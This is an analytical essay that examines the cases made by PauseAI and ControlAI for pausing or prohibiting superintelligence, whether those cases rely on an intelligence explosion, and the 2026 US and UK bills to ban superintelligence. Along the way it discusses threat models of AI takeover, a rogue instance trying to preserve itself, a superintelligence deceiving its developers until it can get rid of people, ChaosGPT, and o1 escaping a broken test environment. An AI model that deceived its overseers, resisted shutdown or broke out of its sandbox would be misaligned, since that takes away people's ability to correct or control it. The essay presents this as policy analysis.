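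PauseAI also argues from evolution. Developers copy and build on the models they find useful and discard the rest. PauseAI thinks that if they keep trying new variations, one instance will eventually try to preserve itself, and that "a single rogue AI is all it takes". Arithmetic supports the first claim. If companies run three million independent instances, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue, the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

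The arithmetic does not show that the rogue AI would succeed. PauseAI's example is ChaosGPT, an agent that someone built on GPT-4 and instructed to destroy humanity. It searched the internet for the most destructive weapon, identified a Soviet nuclear bomb and posted a tweet about it. PauseAI says it got no further because it wasn't that smart. A single rogue AI is therefore enough only if it can defeat everyone else, including all the well-behaved AI systems, so this part of the argument depends on that AI having a decisive strategic advantage.

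Selection could also favor models that accept being switched off, because developers can discard those that resist. PauseAI replies that a superintelligence might behave well until it was certain it could get rid of us. This is reasonable for a system that can deceive its developers for long enough. If AI advanced slowly, though, weaker systems would presumably try such deception first and give people a warning.

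PauseAI also warns that even if scientists solved alignment, whoever operated an obedient superintelligence could design new weapons, hack all computers and overthrow governments, so it wants democratic control as well as proof of safety. An operator with that much power would have a decisive strategic advantage, but a milder version of the worry doesn't require one. A government could use an obedient and merely very capable AI to watch and repress its own citizens, even if it couldn't conquer its neighbours.

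An intelligence explosion plays almost no part in PauseAI's argument for a pause. PauseAI mentions self-improvement as one of several things an AI might want. When it lists the advantages of software over brains, it says that an AI could become more capable by adding hardware, but doesn't mention that an AI could do research on itself.

PauseAI also cites AI researchers' average estimate of a 14% chance of very bad outcomes, such as extinction, once we build a superintelligent AI. The estimate assumes superintelligence but not an intelligence explosion. But some of the researchers presumably expected a sudden takeover and others didn't, so the 14% may not hold for a reader who rules one out.

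PauseAI's *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* follows a similar pattern. PauseAI argues that a superintelligence that pursues goals in the real world is likely to exist, that some instance of it will attempt a takeover and probably succeed, and that the result will be permanent and probably bad for most people. The takeover may be sudden or take months. PauseAI thinks self-improvement is one of seven advantages a superintelligence would have over people, along with speed, energy, memory, the ability to run many copies, better cooperation between those copies, and freedom from the needs of a human body.

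PauseAI's argument may still need an intelligence explosion, at a step where PauseAI doesn't mention one. PauseAI expects the first superintelligence that can take over to do so at once, because it can then prevent others from taking over. This assumes that the first system is well ahead of the second. An explosion could create that gap by widening a small lead. Without one, a rival company might have an equally capable system a few months later, and the first system would have to take over before then.

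PauseAI also compares a world with a superintelligence in it to a country without a government, which it calls fundamentally unstable. But countries have lived without a world government for centuries, and although they have fought many wars, none has conquered all the others. A stronger argument might be that rival AI systems would cooperate against people, but PauseAI discusses cooperation only between copies of one system.

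PauseAI's reasons for a pause go beyond takeover. It summarizes its general page on risks as "AI threatens our democracy, our technology, and our species". It also has separate pages on hacking and on environmental damage, and one of its environmental complaints is that robots use enormous amounts of energy.

### Elmore's coalition

PauseAI US accepts an even wider range of reasons for a pause. In Holly Elmore's question-and-answer post, someone asked how she would appeal to people like them, who worried about misinformation, plagiarism, job loss and climate costs but were highly sceptical of extinction, and of any singularity (runaway technological change) in the near future. Elmore replied that PauseAI US is a coalition of people who want to pause the training of frontier models "for whatever reason they may have".

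Besides people who fear extinction, Elmore named artists who worry about copyright and their jobs, actors who want to protect their digital identities, and diplomats whose main concern is equality between rich and poor parts of the world. She also named climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and people who fear that a singularity would take away human agency. Her own main fear is extinction, and she said the same of most leaders across the PauseAI groups. She is also very concerned about digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems can feel, and considers a pause the only safe next step for their sake.

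Elmore makes two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that people should stop making a powerful technology more powerful when they don't understand it, whatever outcome they fear most. This is close to the open letter's reasoning and doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a single winner. It is also the better claim because it gives a reason to halt training specifically.

The other claim is that a pause serves all these groups, so they have no reason to compete. They may well have no reason to compete, but that doesn't mean a pause would solve their problems. People can already make deepfakes with existing models, which would remain if the training of larger ones stopped. Companies could also keep selling models already trained on the drawings of artists who object. The diplomats might have a better case for a pause, since poorer countries could catch up while the leaders paused,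 but they might also fear that it would keep their countries dependent on today's leading companies.

### The London march of February 2026

In its press release for the march of 28 February, PauseAI (2026) gave loss of control and extinction as its main reasons for a pause. It quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, who said that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies build a superintelligence. The average on PauseAI's website is 14 percent, near the low end of that range. Joseph Miller said that if the companies don't know how to make the technology safe, a pause is the only sensible option. Nobody in the press release mentioned an intelligence explosion.

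PauseAI's partners had other aims. Pull the Plug campaigns against the harms of current AI products, and Assemble campaigns for citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to decide on policy. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reported that the coalition asked the government to carry out such assemblies' decisions and to support a global pause on frontier research. These demands could conflict, because an assembly might decide against a pause. The sign-up page, *March Against The Machines*, cited the ways AI was changing how people work, write, think and talk as its reasons.

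Outside Google DeepMind's headquarters, Fournes listed the marchers' concerns as safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity. He told them that when so many people with different perspectives say the same thing, maybe it's time to listen.

The marchers' views varied more than his speech suggested. A musician told Transformer that he wanted a kind of licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI, which would regulate its use rather than its training. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, wanted the movement to discuss both present harms and what she called less likely but very serious scenarios. However, a volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) that the marchers "were asking for a pause". She also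 put the crowd in the thousands, while Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, which makes her account a less reliable description of the event.

Da Rui and Fournes later claimed that people who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly that ended the day. If true, this would be quite good evidence that people come to support a pause for reasons unrelated to takeover. But a commenter who was there denied it, and said that people sat at tables of about eight and shared their worries, then someone from each table read out a list. Before the march began, the organisers had already agreed to ask for a pause. The commenter supports PauseAI and was considering a donation, so there is little reason to suspect hostility.

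The same person complained that a PauseAI representative had given a speech without mentioning extinction. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leadership team did talk about existential risk. Both accounts could be true if they describe different speakers.

### The case for a social movement

Da Rui and Fournes wrote their essay for people who already worry about AI catastrophe. They say their ultimate goal is to prevent catastrophe, and they would support a better means than a pause if they found one. They organise around a pause because a movement needs one clear demand and can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies.

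Da Rui and Fournes answer four objections. The first is that public opinion has little influence on decisions of this kind, and they answer it with the story of the member of the European Parliament. The second is that a movement can't grow fast enough, and they point to what PauseAI has done on very little money. The third is that a pause is impossible, and they answer that this belief is one of the reasons nobody tries. The last, and the most relevant to a coalition, is that a mass movement may drift away from its purpose or turn against AI in general.

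Da Rui and Fournes's remedy is central control of the message. National chapters must not contradict a set of founding documents, or they lose the name. The two also want to avoid association with general anti-AI sentiment, so that nobody mistakes them for Luddites. This differs a good deal from Elmore's open invitation. They welcome people with other worries, and their campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment, but they describe employment as an accessible entry point to a conversation about extinction.

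The essay contains little argument for the pause itself, but one of its reasons for acting soon does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Da Rui and Fournes argue that the longer governments keep putting AI into public services, defence and other critical infrastructure, the harder it will be to act against the companies that supply it. They also fear that companies will use powerful AI to shape public opinion, and that people will gradually lose influence over their own affairs. This reason is stronger if AI advances slowly, because dependence takes years to build up. But it concerns the use of AI more than the training of larger models, so a government could also respond by limiting what it buys.

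### Autumn 2026

Frightening news seems to have brought in more recruits than the jobs campaign did. In their essay, da Rui and Fournes counted about 200 volunteer applications a month. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, which reproduces a newspaper report of October 2026, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so the warning may not explain the whole rise.

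The news also affected Pull the Plug, which began with a focus on the harms of current products. A 28-year-old bartender who helped disrupt a technology dinner had joined the group after a summer of growing alarm about catastrophic risk. The two wings of the protest movement may therefore be moving closer together, as fear of catastrophe draws people to both.

Yeni Şafak quoted three protesters by name at the November march in London, and all three talked about extinction. Josh, 24, feared an AI smarter than all humans. Chris, 33, who thought strong superintelligence might be a year or two away, said an AI might wipe out human life in its quest for more power, which is roughly PauseAI's argument about sub-goals. He called cybersecurity a massive but separate concern, and wanted a moratorium because of the extra risk from the most dangerous systems. Three people are too few to represent the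 marchers, and PauseAI UK organised this march, so more of its own supporters probably attended than in February.

### Independent support and extra supporters

Fournes's argument outside DeepMind's headquarters would be good if the marchers had reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the fear of takeover justifies a pause, and a 30% chance that an unrelated reason does. The chance that at least one of them does is 51%. But the figures combine this way only if both reasons justify a pause. If the unrelated reason justifies a copyright law instead, the chance that a pause is justified is still 30%.

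Most of the coalition's grievances are of that kind. Copyright, deepfakes and actors' likenesses call for rules about data and the use of existing models. A halt would delay systems that could replace more workers, but companies could keep replacing people with the models they have. The environmental complaint gives some support to a halt, because training uses electricity, but limits on data centres would address it more directly.

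A few reasons for halting training don't depend on a sudden takeover. Nobody can reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. People might gradually lose control of systems they don't understand. Elmore's concern about digital sentience also directly supports a halt, because a company can't make a system suffer if it never builds it. But the evidence that AI systems can feel is much weaker than the evidence that they misbehave. Many people who hold these views also fear extinction, so their support for a halt is less independent of that fear than it looks from a list of concerns.

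Extra supporters still matter in politics. A member of parliament who receives 500 letters asking for a pause may not care why people wrote them. But supporters who don't share the main reason for a pause may leave once their own demands are met. If the British government banned companies from scraping artists' work, the illustrators at the February march would have much less reason to demand a halt on training.

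A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay, who favours a halt himself, passed on the worry that skilled politicians or companies would take over the political will the movement creates. AI companies might set up a body to approve research, then use it to block their competitors and exempt themselves. The historical example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to restrain the railways but which the railways may have ended up using against competition. Da Rui replied that the danger was real, and that a clear demand, careful policy drafting and volunteers who understand the purpose could guard against it. Volunteers who joined over jobs or copyright would be the hardest to prepare, because they might see a body that blocked smaller companies' research as a victory.

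## Why ControlAI says superintelligence must be prohibited

ControlAI gives lawmakers one main reason to prohibit superintelligence, which is that no one has a method for controlling it. Its task is easier than that of PauseAI, which has to hold together people who want a pause for different reasons. ControlAI set out its argument at length in *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 and has published shorter versions since.

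### The three phases

ControlAI wrote the plan on the assumption that AI could drive humanity extinct. The plan is meant to solve that problem for at least 20 years and lead to a stable world, without one country imposing it on the rest. The group says it made its own plan because it found no other that tried to deal with the whole problem.

In Phase 0, Safety, ControlAI proposes that countries immediately adopt laws and institutions strong enough to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The measures include bans on AI systems that improve other AI systems or break out of their environment, and licences for the most capable models.

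Phase 1, Stability, is meant to keep those rules from collapsing. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, recorded the same month, Andrea Miotti, the plan's lead author, said that a country that limits itself while others rush ahead will start to question whether its limits are worthwhile. He therefore wanted an international inspectorate and a shared laboratory whose discoveries would reward the countries that joined.

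Phase 2, Flourishing, is about the science that ControlAI thinks is missing: a theory of intelligence, ways to measure it, and engineering methods that make a system safe by design. With these, people could build transformative AI, which would change the economy and society on a vast scale, and keep it under human control.

None of the phases ends with superintelligence. Miotti told the podcast that he wanted AI as a tool and "not as a successor species". When the host suggested waiting as long as it takes to understand and align such systems, Miotti seemed to agree, so he may not want the ban to be permanent.

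The host also asked why the plan specifies 20 years and not five or 50. Miotti called the number a forcing function. People who work on policy often settle for measures that help a little, he said, and having a number makes them ask whether the whole package would prevent superintelligence for that long. The 20 years is therefore more a requirement for the plan to meet than a date when the prohibition ends. He chose 20 because governments are slow, and they would have to build new institutions, reach agreement with their rivals and lay the foundations of a new science. He thought they might do all this sooner, but he said people underestimate how long such things take, and he didn't think humanity could risk missing the deadline.

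These reasons concern how fast governments act, so they would hold about as well whether AI improved quickly or slowly. Miotti didn't expect a quiet 20 years either. At the current rate, he said, machines would take over most labour even without superintelligence, and whoever controlled them would have enormous economic and military power. The shared laboratory is partly meant to spread that power. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't remove this danger, which the blogger David Wood, writing as dw2 (2025) in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, thinks deserves as much attention as misaligned superintelligence.

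### The argument, premise by premise

ControlAI's argument for Phase 0 runs roughly as follows:

1. People can create AI that rivals us, and companies are investing to create AI that far surpasses us.
2. Nobody has a method of controlling something more intelligent than people.
3. Nobody can predict how intelligent an advanced model will be before building it, and developers measure it poorly even afterwards.
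4. An attempt to build superintelligence that succeeded would therefore risk our extinction.
5. Governments must therefore prevent anyone from making the attempt.

ControlAI supported the first premise badly. One reader checked the factual claims in the introduction and judged about half of them accurate. ControlAI's source for the claim that AI can rival humanity was an article by someone who gave ChatGPT an IQ test in 2023. Another reader pointed out that the sources ControlAI cited to show that the companies were certain about superintelligence were full of phrases like "could arrive". The first reader still thought that AI probably could rival humanity, and the evidence for this is much better now than it was in 2024.

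Miotti estimated on the podcast that superintelligence might arrive in three to 15 years. The shorter figure came from Sam Altman, and the longer one allowed for the possibility that building ever larger models would stop working so well. He said the exact timing didn't matter in a deep sense. Even in 15 years, he said, we would be in real trouble because the problem of control would still need solving.

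Miotti used chatbots to explain why control is unsolved. Companies shape them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. He compared this to using candy and a stick to train an animal you don't understand. The trainers learn little about what is going on inside the model or how it will behave in situations they haven't tested. He said that even the companies didn't expect the method to work on a superintelligence, and that he hadn't seen a real plan from any of them.

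Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute who also worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is less pessimistic about the plans. According to an account of an interview with him by Tom Reed, the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling a superintelligence, and Irving thinks they could work. But nobody has a strong argument that they will. Irving knows these methods first-hand and doesn't run a campaign, but he is working on aligning superintelligence himself, so he presumably thinks it is possible.

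Irving's view supports a milder premise than ControlAI's. Miotti called extinction the default outcome and said he believed we would die if anyone could simply develop superintelligence. Irving thinks building it now would be a gamble. That may be reason enough to stop, but someone who gives the companies' plans a 90% chance of working will weigh the benefits of continuing differently from someone who gives them no chance.

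ControlAI wants to stop well short of superintelligence because it believes developers can't predict what a model will be able to do before they build it. If scientists could say how much intelligence is too much, Miotti explained, governments could draw a line there, add a safety margin, and let companies do what they liked below it. Engineers can do this with bridges because they can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before anyone builds it. AI developers can't do the same. From scaling laws, which are observed regularities in how models improve with more computing power and data, they can predict that a larger model will be better, but not at what point it will be able to persuade people or write code as well as a professional. Miotti compared this to the study of heat before anybody had a reliable measure of temperature.

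This premise depends partly on how much more capable each new model is than the last. If the gain is small, developers can test the model, find it slightly more dangerous, and stop, but testing comes too late if a single training run can produce a big leap. Such a leap doesn't require AI to improve itself, so the premise would still hold without an intelligence explosion, though steady progress would weaken it. Miotti partly answered this objection by saying that developers sometimes discover what a model can do a year after they finish testing it. Small gains are less reassuring if developers don't fully know what the last model can do.

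### Where the explosion and the takeover come in

ControlAI appeals to an intelligence explosion most openly when it explains the ban on AI systems that improve AI systems. In its plan, the ban is meant to prevent an explosion that nobody foresees or can manage, and to stop a determined developer from using AI to get around the other limits. Miotti called the ban crucial because AI systems improving one another at machine speed would nullify every other safeguard.

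The main argument doesn't need this appeal, because human researchers might build an uncontrollable superintelligence within Miotti's 15 years without help from AI. The ban's second purpose doesn't need it either, because a company could use AI to find more efficient training methods and so get around a limit on computing power, even if the gains soon ran out.

Miotti gave almost the same reason for banning systems that can break out of their environment, and it has nothing to do with self-improvement. If a prisoner can open the cell door, he said, the cell is useless. His example was o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on a computer-security puzzle that turned out to be broken. The model gained control of the machine running the puzzle, started a new copy of the puzzle, and solved that copy. Miotti acknowledged that o1 had crossed only one boundary and never left the server. The case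 is still evidence that an ordinary model can get past a safeguard without an intelligence explosion.

The explosion matters more to Miotti's claim about how capable an AI must be before it is dangerous. He argued that an AI as competent as a person could do AI research, which would lead to a very rapid acceleration, so human-level AI is already in "the danger territory". Without an explosion, such an AI might stay at roughly human level for years, and a ban on superintelligence could permit it. ControlAI would then have to justify stopping at human level by arguing that nobody can tell human-level AI from something more powerful. That argument is weaker, and better ways of measuring AI capability would weaken it further.

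ControlAI's premise that nobody can control something more intelligent than themselves also gives some reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would happen. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (August 2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would have much the same reasons to fear the more capable system that resulted as people have to fear AI. If ControlAI's premise is right, the AI couldn't control that system either. An AI might still improve itself because its developers told it to, or because it had found a way to give its successor the same goals. Salib doesn't think his conclusion makes AI safe. He writes that if self-improvement is less likely than people assume, regulators should concentrate more on the other risks.

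The argument depends much more heavily on the claim that a superintelligence could overpower everyone. The podcast's host objected that engineers often build things before anyone has a grand theory. People made steam engines, some failed, and the next ones were better. Miotti replied that people can learn from a factory explosion because it doesn't end human history, but a technology that endangers all of humanity would allow few retries or none. He pointed out that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had a theory, so they could at least calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

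This is the single-attempt argument again, so it works only if the superintelligence has a decisive strategic advantage. ControlAI's home page defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any nation, which comes close to assuming that advantage. The claim is then largely true by definition, but it remains uncertain whether companies will ever build systems that powerful.

Miotti thinks everybody would lose if superintelligence were built, including the company or country that built it first, and the only winner would be the superintelligence. He also saw no way for one country to take over the others without a conflict, which among nuclear powers could mean nuclear war. So his case for a ban doesn't include the familiar argument that a country must win the race because the winner will rule the world.

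### How the wording changed

In early 2025, ControlAI's *Our Campaign* repeated the opening of *A Narrow Path* almost word for word and added that ideologically motivated groups, backed by big technology companies, were driving an arms race towards AI at least as intelligent as humanity. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission on the American government's AI strategy, introduced the group more soberly as an organisation concerned with global security risks from advanced AI. Miotti also helped Arthur Frost, who writes for the animation channel Rational Animations, with the script of *RA x ControlAI video*, which is aimed at the general public. The video extrapolates from today's chatbots to AI with "God-like capabilities".

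The Direct Institutional Plan, published in March 2025, is mostly about how to win political support and makes its case for prevention in only a few sentences. In it, ControlAI argues that companies are racing to build superintelligence, that humanity risks losing control if they succeed in the next few years, and that scientists, world leaders and the companies' own chief executives have warned of extinction. ControlAI relies on the authority of those who gave the warnings and doesn't explain how people would lose control. It also argues for acting through ordinary politics, saying that governments should apply to AI the standards of other high-risk industries and that people should stop treating the race as inevitable. It believes scientists and executives have known about the danger for over a decade and responded with fatalism.

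Under ControlAI's plan, countries would adopt the rules at home first and build pressure for a treaty as they go. This makes sense if they have years to do it, but much less if an intelligence explosion could come at any moment.

By 2026, ControlAI had almost stopped mentioning self-improving AI in its public case. Of the six endorsements on its campaign page, only the one from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy mentions it. Stuart Russell objects to going ahead without any concrete plan for control. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, says the companies aren't on track to solve the critical problems. The page also mentions accelerating progress, but only as a reason to expect superintelligence soon.

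In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), Miotti defined superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that are "powerful enough to outcompete humanity" and that no human can control. He wrote this a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and two months after a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and these events probably shaped his definition.

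In the 2024 version, the danger came from one system that outgrew everyone else. In the newer version, many systems could outcompete people over years by doing more of the work and making more of the decisions, though Miotti also says the swarms could overpower governments. The newer version is much easier to reconcile with a world that has no sudden takeover.

The other change is that Miotti now includes the lack of control in his definition of superintelligence. In 2024 the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence was a premise, which a reader could dispute. Under the new definition, a company that thinks it can control its swarm can say that it isn't building superintelligence. People would then have to argue about whether the company was right, and the premise about prediction implies that nobody can settle this beforehand.

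### Pacing or prohibition

Miotti's article was partly a reply to the companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Altman had promised to match that commitment and Musk had posted "Dario is right".

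Miotti wrote that simply slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" and that only a worldwide prohibition could prevent extinction. He has a point, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would be no safer in 2035 than in 2029.

ControlAI rejects a ban on new data centres, partly because it thinks the ban would constrain only one part of what companies need. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that companies could still improve their algorithms or build abroad, and that Chinese companies would carry on. ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence directly, along with the technologies that lead to it.

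Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote a July 2026 essay on slowing the race, gave a reason for delay that Miotti doesn't answer. Both also worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it creates. Larsen wanted its development to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than one.

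Some simple arithmetic shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that researchers have the same chance each year of finding a reliable way to control superintelligence. Their chance of finding it before superintelligence arrives is then:

| Chance of success each year | If it arrives after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 88% |

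The top row, where research makes no progress, is the only one in which delay has no effect. Miotti can't assume research makes no progress, because his own plan uses the 20 years to build a science of intelligence. His claim is therefore too strong as stated.

He could make a better argument. Even in the table's bottom row, companies that took a decade would have a 35% chance of reaching superintelligence without knowing how to control it. If they had agreed only to go more slowly, they could build it anyway, whereas a prohibition would make them wait. Evaluators and coordination could help slow a dangerous project, but somebody also needs the authority to stop it. So ControlAI's strongest reply is that a deadline is the wrong kind of limit, which also applies to its own 20-year ban. If governments let the ban lapse on schedule, there would still be a 12% chance in the bottom row that nobody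 knew how to control superintelligence.

Companies could also call almost anything pacing. IFP, an American think tank that has proposed ways to reduce the risks of automated AI research, notes that deliberately pacing this research might still let AI improve much faster than it does today. IFP sees this as an advantage, because governments could reduce the danger without giving up innovation. Miotti would presumably take it as confirmation that pacing is a weak restraint.

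Advocates of pacing can reply that a ban won't delay anything if nobody adopts it. Amodei's first step, by contrast, needs the consent of only one company. In a November 2024 post, dw2 compared four policies, from urging developers to be careful to halting all improvement in AI. He wrote that any global restriction seems to require an impossible degree of cooperation for an implausibly long time, and could hold back AI tools that would help with other dangers. He still preferred something close to ControlAI's plan, with the option to tighten it, or to hand development to a single body if the science went well.

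Miotti answers that governments can move quickly once they understand the danger. He writes that three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 British parliamentarians called on the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's bill. That is impressively fast, but signing a statement is much easier than enforcing a worldwide ban for 20 years.

A strict ban might also reduce the yearly chance of success in the table, because researchers would have no highly capable models to study. But building more capable models to study them also brings superintelligence closer, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

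The two proposals don't really conflict until superintelligence is close, because a government could make companies slow down now and still forbid them to build it. Irving thinks the companies' plans might work, but he also believes governments should already have begun to slow the race. The disagreement is sharper if companies present pacing as a reason not to legislate, and Miotti seems to suspect them of this when he says that they "seized the moment".

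### Speed or control

The case for pacing depends more on AI progress being fast than ControlAI's case does. Amodei wrote in his essay that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and Larsen contrasts progress that takes a decade with progress that takes a year. If there is no intelligence explosion, progress might take a decade anyway, and advocates of pacing would already have much of what they want. They could still ask for more time for governments to catch up, but less urgently.

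ControlAI's case would change little if an intelligence explosion were proved impossible. Miotti could delete a few passages about machine speed, find another reason for treating human-level AI as dangerous, and keep the rest. A reliable way to control superintelligence would remove his main reason for the ban, however fast AI was improving. He told the podcast that misuse and the concentration of power would still be great challenges, but that people would face them after escaping the threat of extinction.

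The inability to control AI is therefore the most important premise, but it isn't enough on its own. People already use systems that they can't fully control, including today's AI agents, without going extinct. ControlAI's argument also requires uncontrolled systems to be strong enough to overpower everyone else, or to outcompete us so gradually that we never find the right moment to stop them. If no system can gain enough power to overpower everyone, only the gradual version is left. Miotti's phrase about outcompeting humanity allows for it, but he has said much less about how it would happen, or why a government with years of warning would need a prohibition rather than a weaker rule.

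## Bans on superintelligence and on AI that improves AI

A bill's definitions or offences can depend on a sudden takeover even if ControlAI's argument for a ban doesn't. By the autumn of 2026, politicians had introduced bills in the US Congress and the British Parliament to ban superintelligence. The bills also cover some of the routes to superintelligence that ControlAI has wanted to close since 2024, especially AI that improves AI.

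### The conditions in *A Narrow Path*

In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI set four conditions that the rules of Phase 0 have to meet:

- "No AIs improving AIs";
- "No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment";
- "No unbounded AIs", meaning systems whose abilities developers can't limit in advance;
- a cap on general intelligence, so that AI systems "cannot reach superhuman level at general tasks".

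The cap is the ban on superintelligence itself, and the other conditions are there to stop anyone, or any AI, from getting round it.

Taken literally, the conditions are much stricter than a ban on superintelligence. Developers can't say in advance everything that a large new model will be able to do, so the condition on unbounded AIs would stop them from training one. A program that automatically tunes a spam filter would also count as an AI improving an AI. ControlAI wrote these phrases as policy goals, and anyone who turns them into criminal law would have to decide exactly what they cover.

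### The American bill

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing their bill and introducing it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people in a wide variety of fields. It also included any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

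An AI that merely matches people is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and most people would not call it superintelligence. On 3 September, the day the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the early definition would have outlawed it.

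The sponsors had dropped the word "match" by the time they introduced the bill. According to their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill counts an AI as superintelligence if it outperforms people at mental work in most fields. An AI also counts if it is powerful enough to wipe out humanity or "disempower" it, for example by overthrowing the federal government. A company could therefore build human-level AI without breaking the permanent ban, though the bill's temporary pause might still stop it.

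Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence. The bill also bans AI with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it.

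The clause on self-modification is meant to stop AI from improving AI. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the press release, he promised to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the British bill, but ControlAI drafted it. In its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI credits a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, with helping to write it. ControlAI published its draft before Sobel presented the bill on 8 September, so his wording may differ.

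ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence. The draft makes it a crime to develop such a system intentionally, or to do work that recklessly risks developing one. Deploying or running one is a separate crime.

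ControlAI then extends the offence to what it calls precursors:

- Companies would have to take precautions against improving four skills in their AI systems: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. The skills count only if the system can use them without meaningful human direction.
- Anyone who intentionally pursues automated AI research and development would commit an offence.
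- Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and tell the government who uses how much.

An individual who develops superintelligence or pursues automated AI research could go to prison for life. A company could pay a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the destruction of its models. The maximum prison sentence in the American bill is 20 years, though a company could also be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

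Sobel has also argued for a separate amendment that would give Britain an AI kill switch. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This test is much harder to meet than the draft bill's, because a system must be able to do all three things, and the first without human help.

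### The bills in December 2026

Neither country had adopted a ban by December 2026. Sanders's bill, S. 5493, was in the Senate commerce committee, and Casar's, H.R. 10538, was in the House oversight committee. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic group, declined to endorse the ban. It praised the sponsors but said it preferred a more measured approach.

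The odds may have improved a little since then. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, but TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive his bill in the next one. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the ban to top her party's agenda from the first day, according to The Standard. President Trump could still veto it, and he told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, far more than the Democrats are likely to have.

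Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that British ministers would not support Sobel's bill but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which an individual member brings forward without the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because parliament gives them so little time.

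### If superintelligence arrives slowly

People would disagree about whether a ban still made sense if companies needed 25 years to build a superintelligence, no intelligence explosion happened on the way, and no single system or owner ever became strong enough to overrule everyone else.

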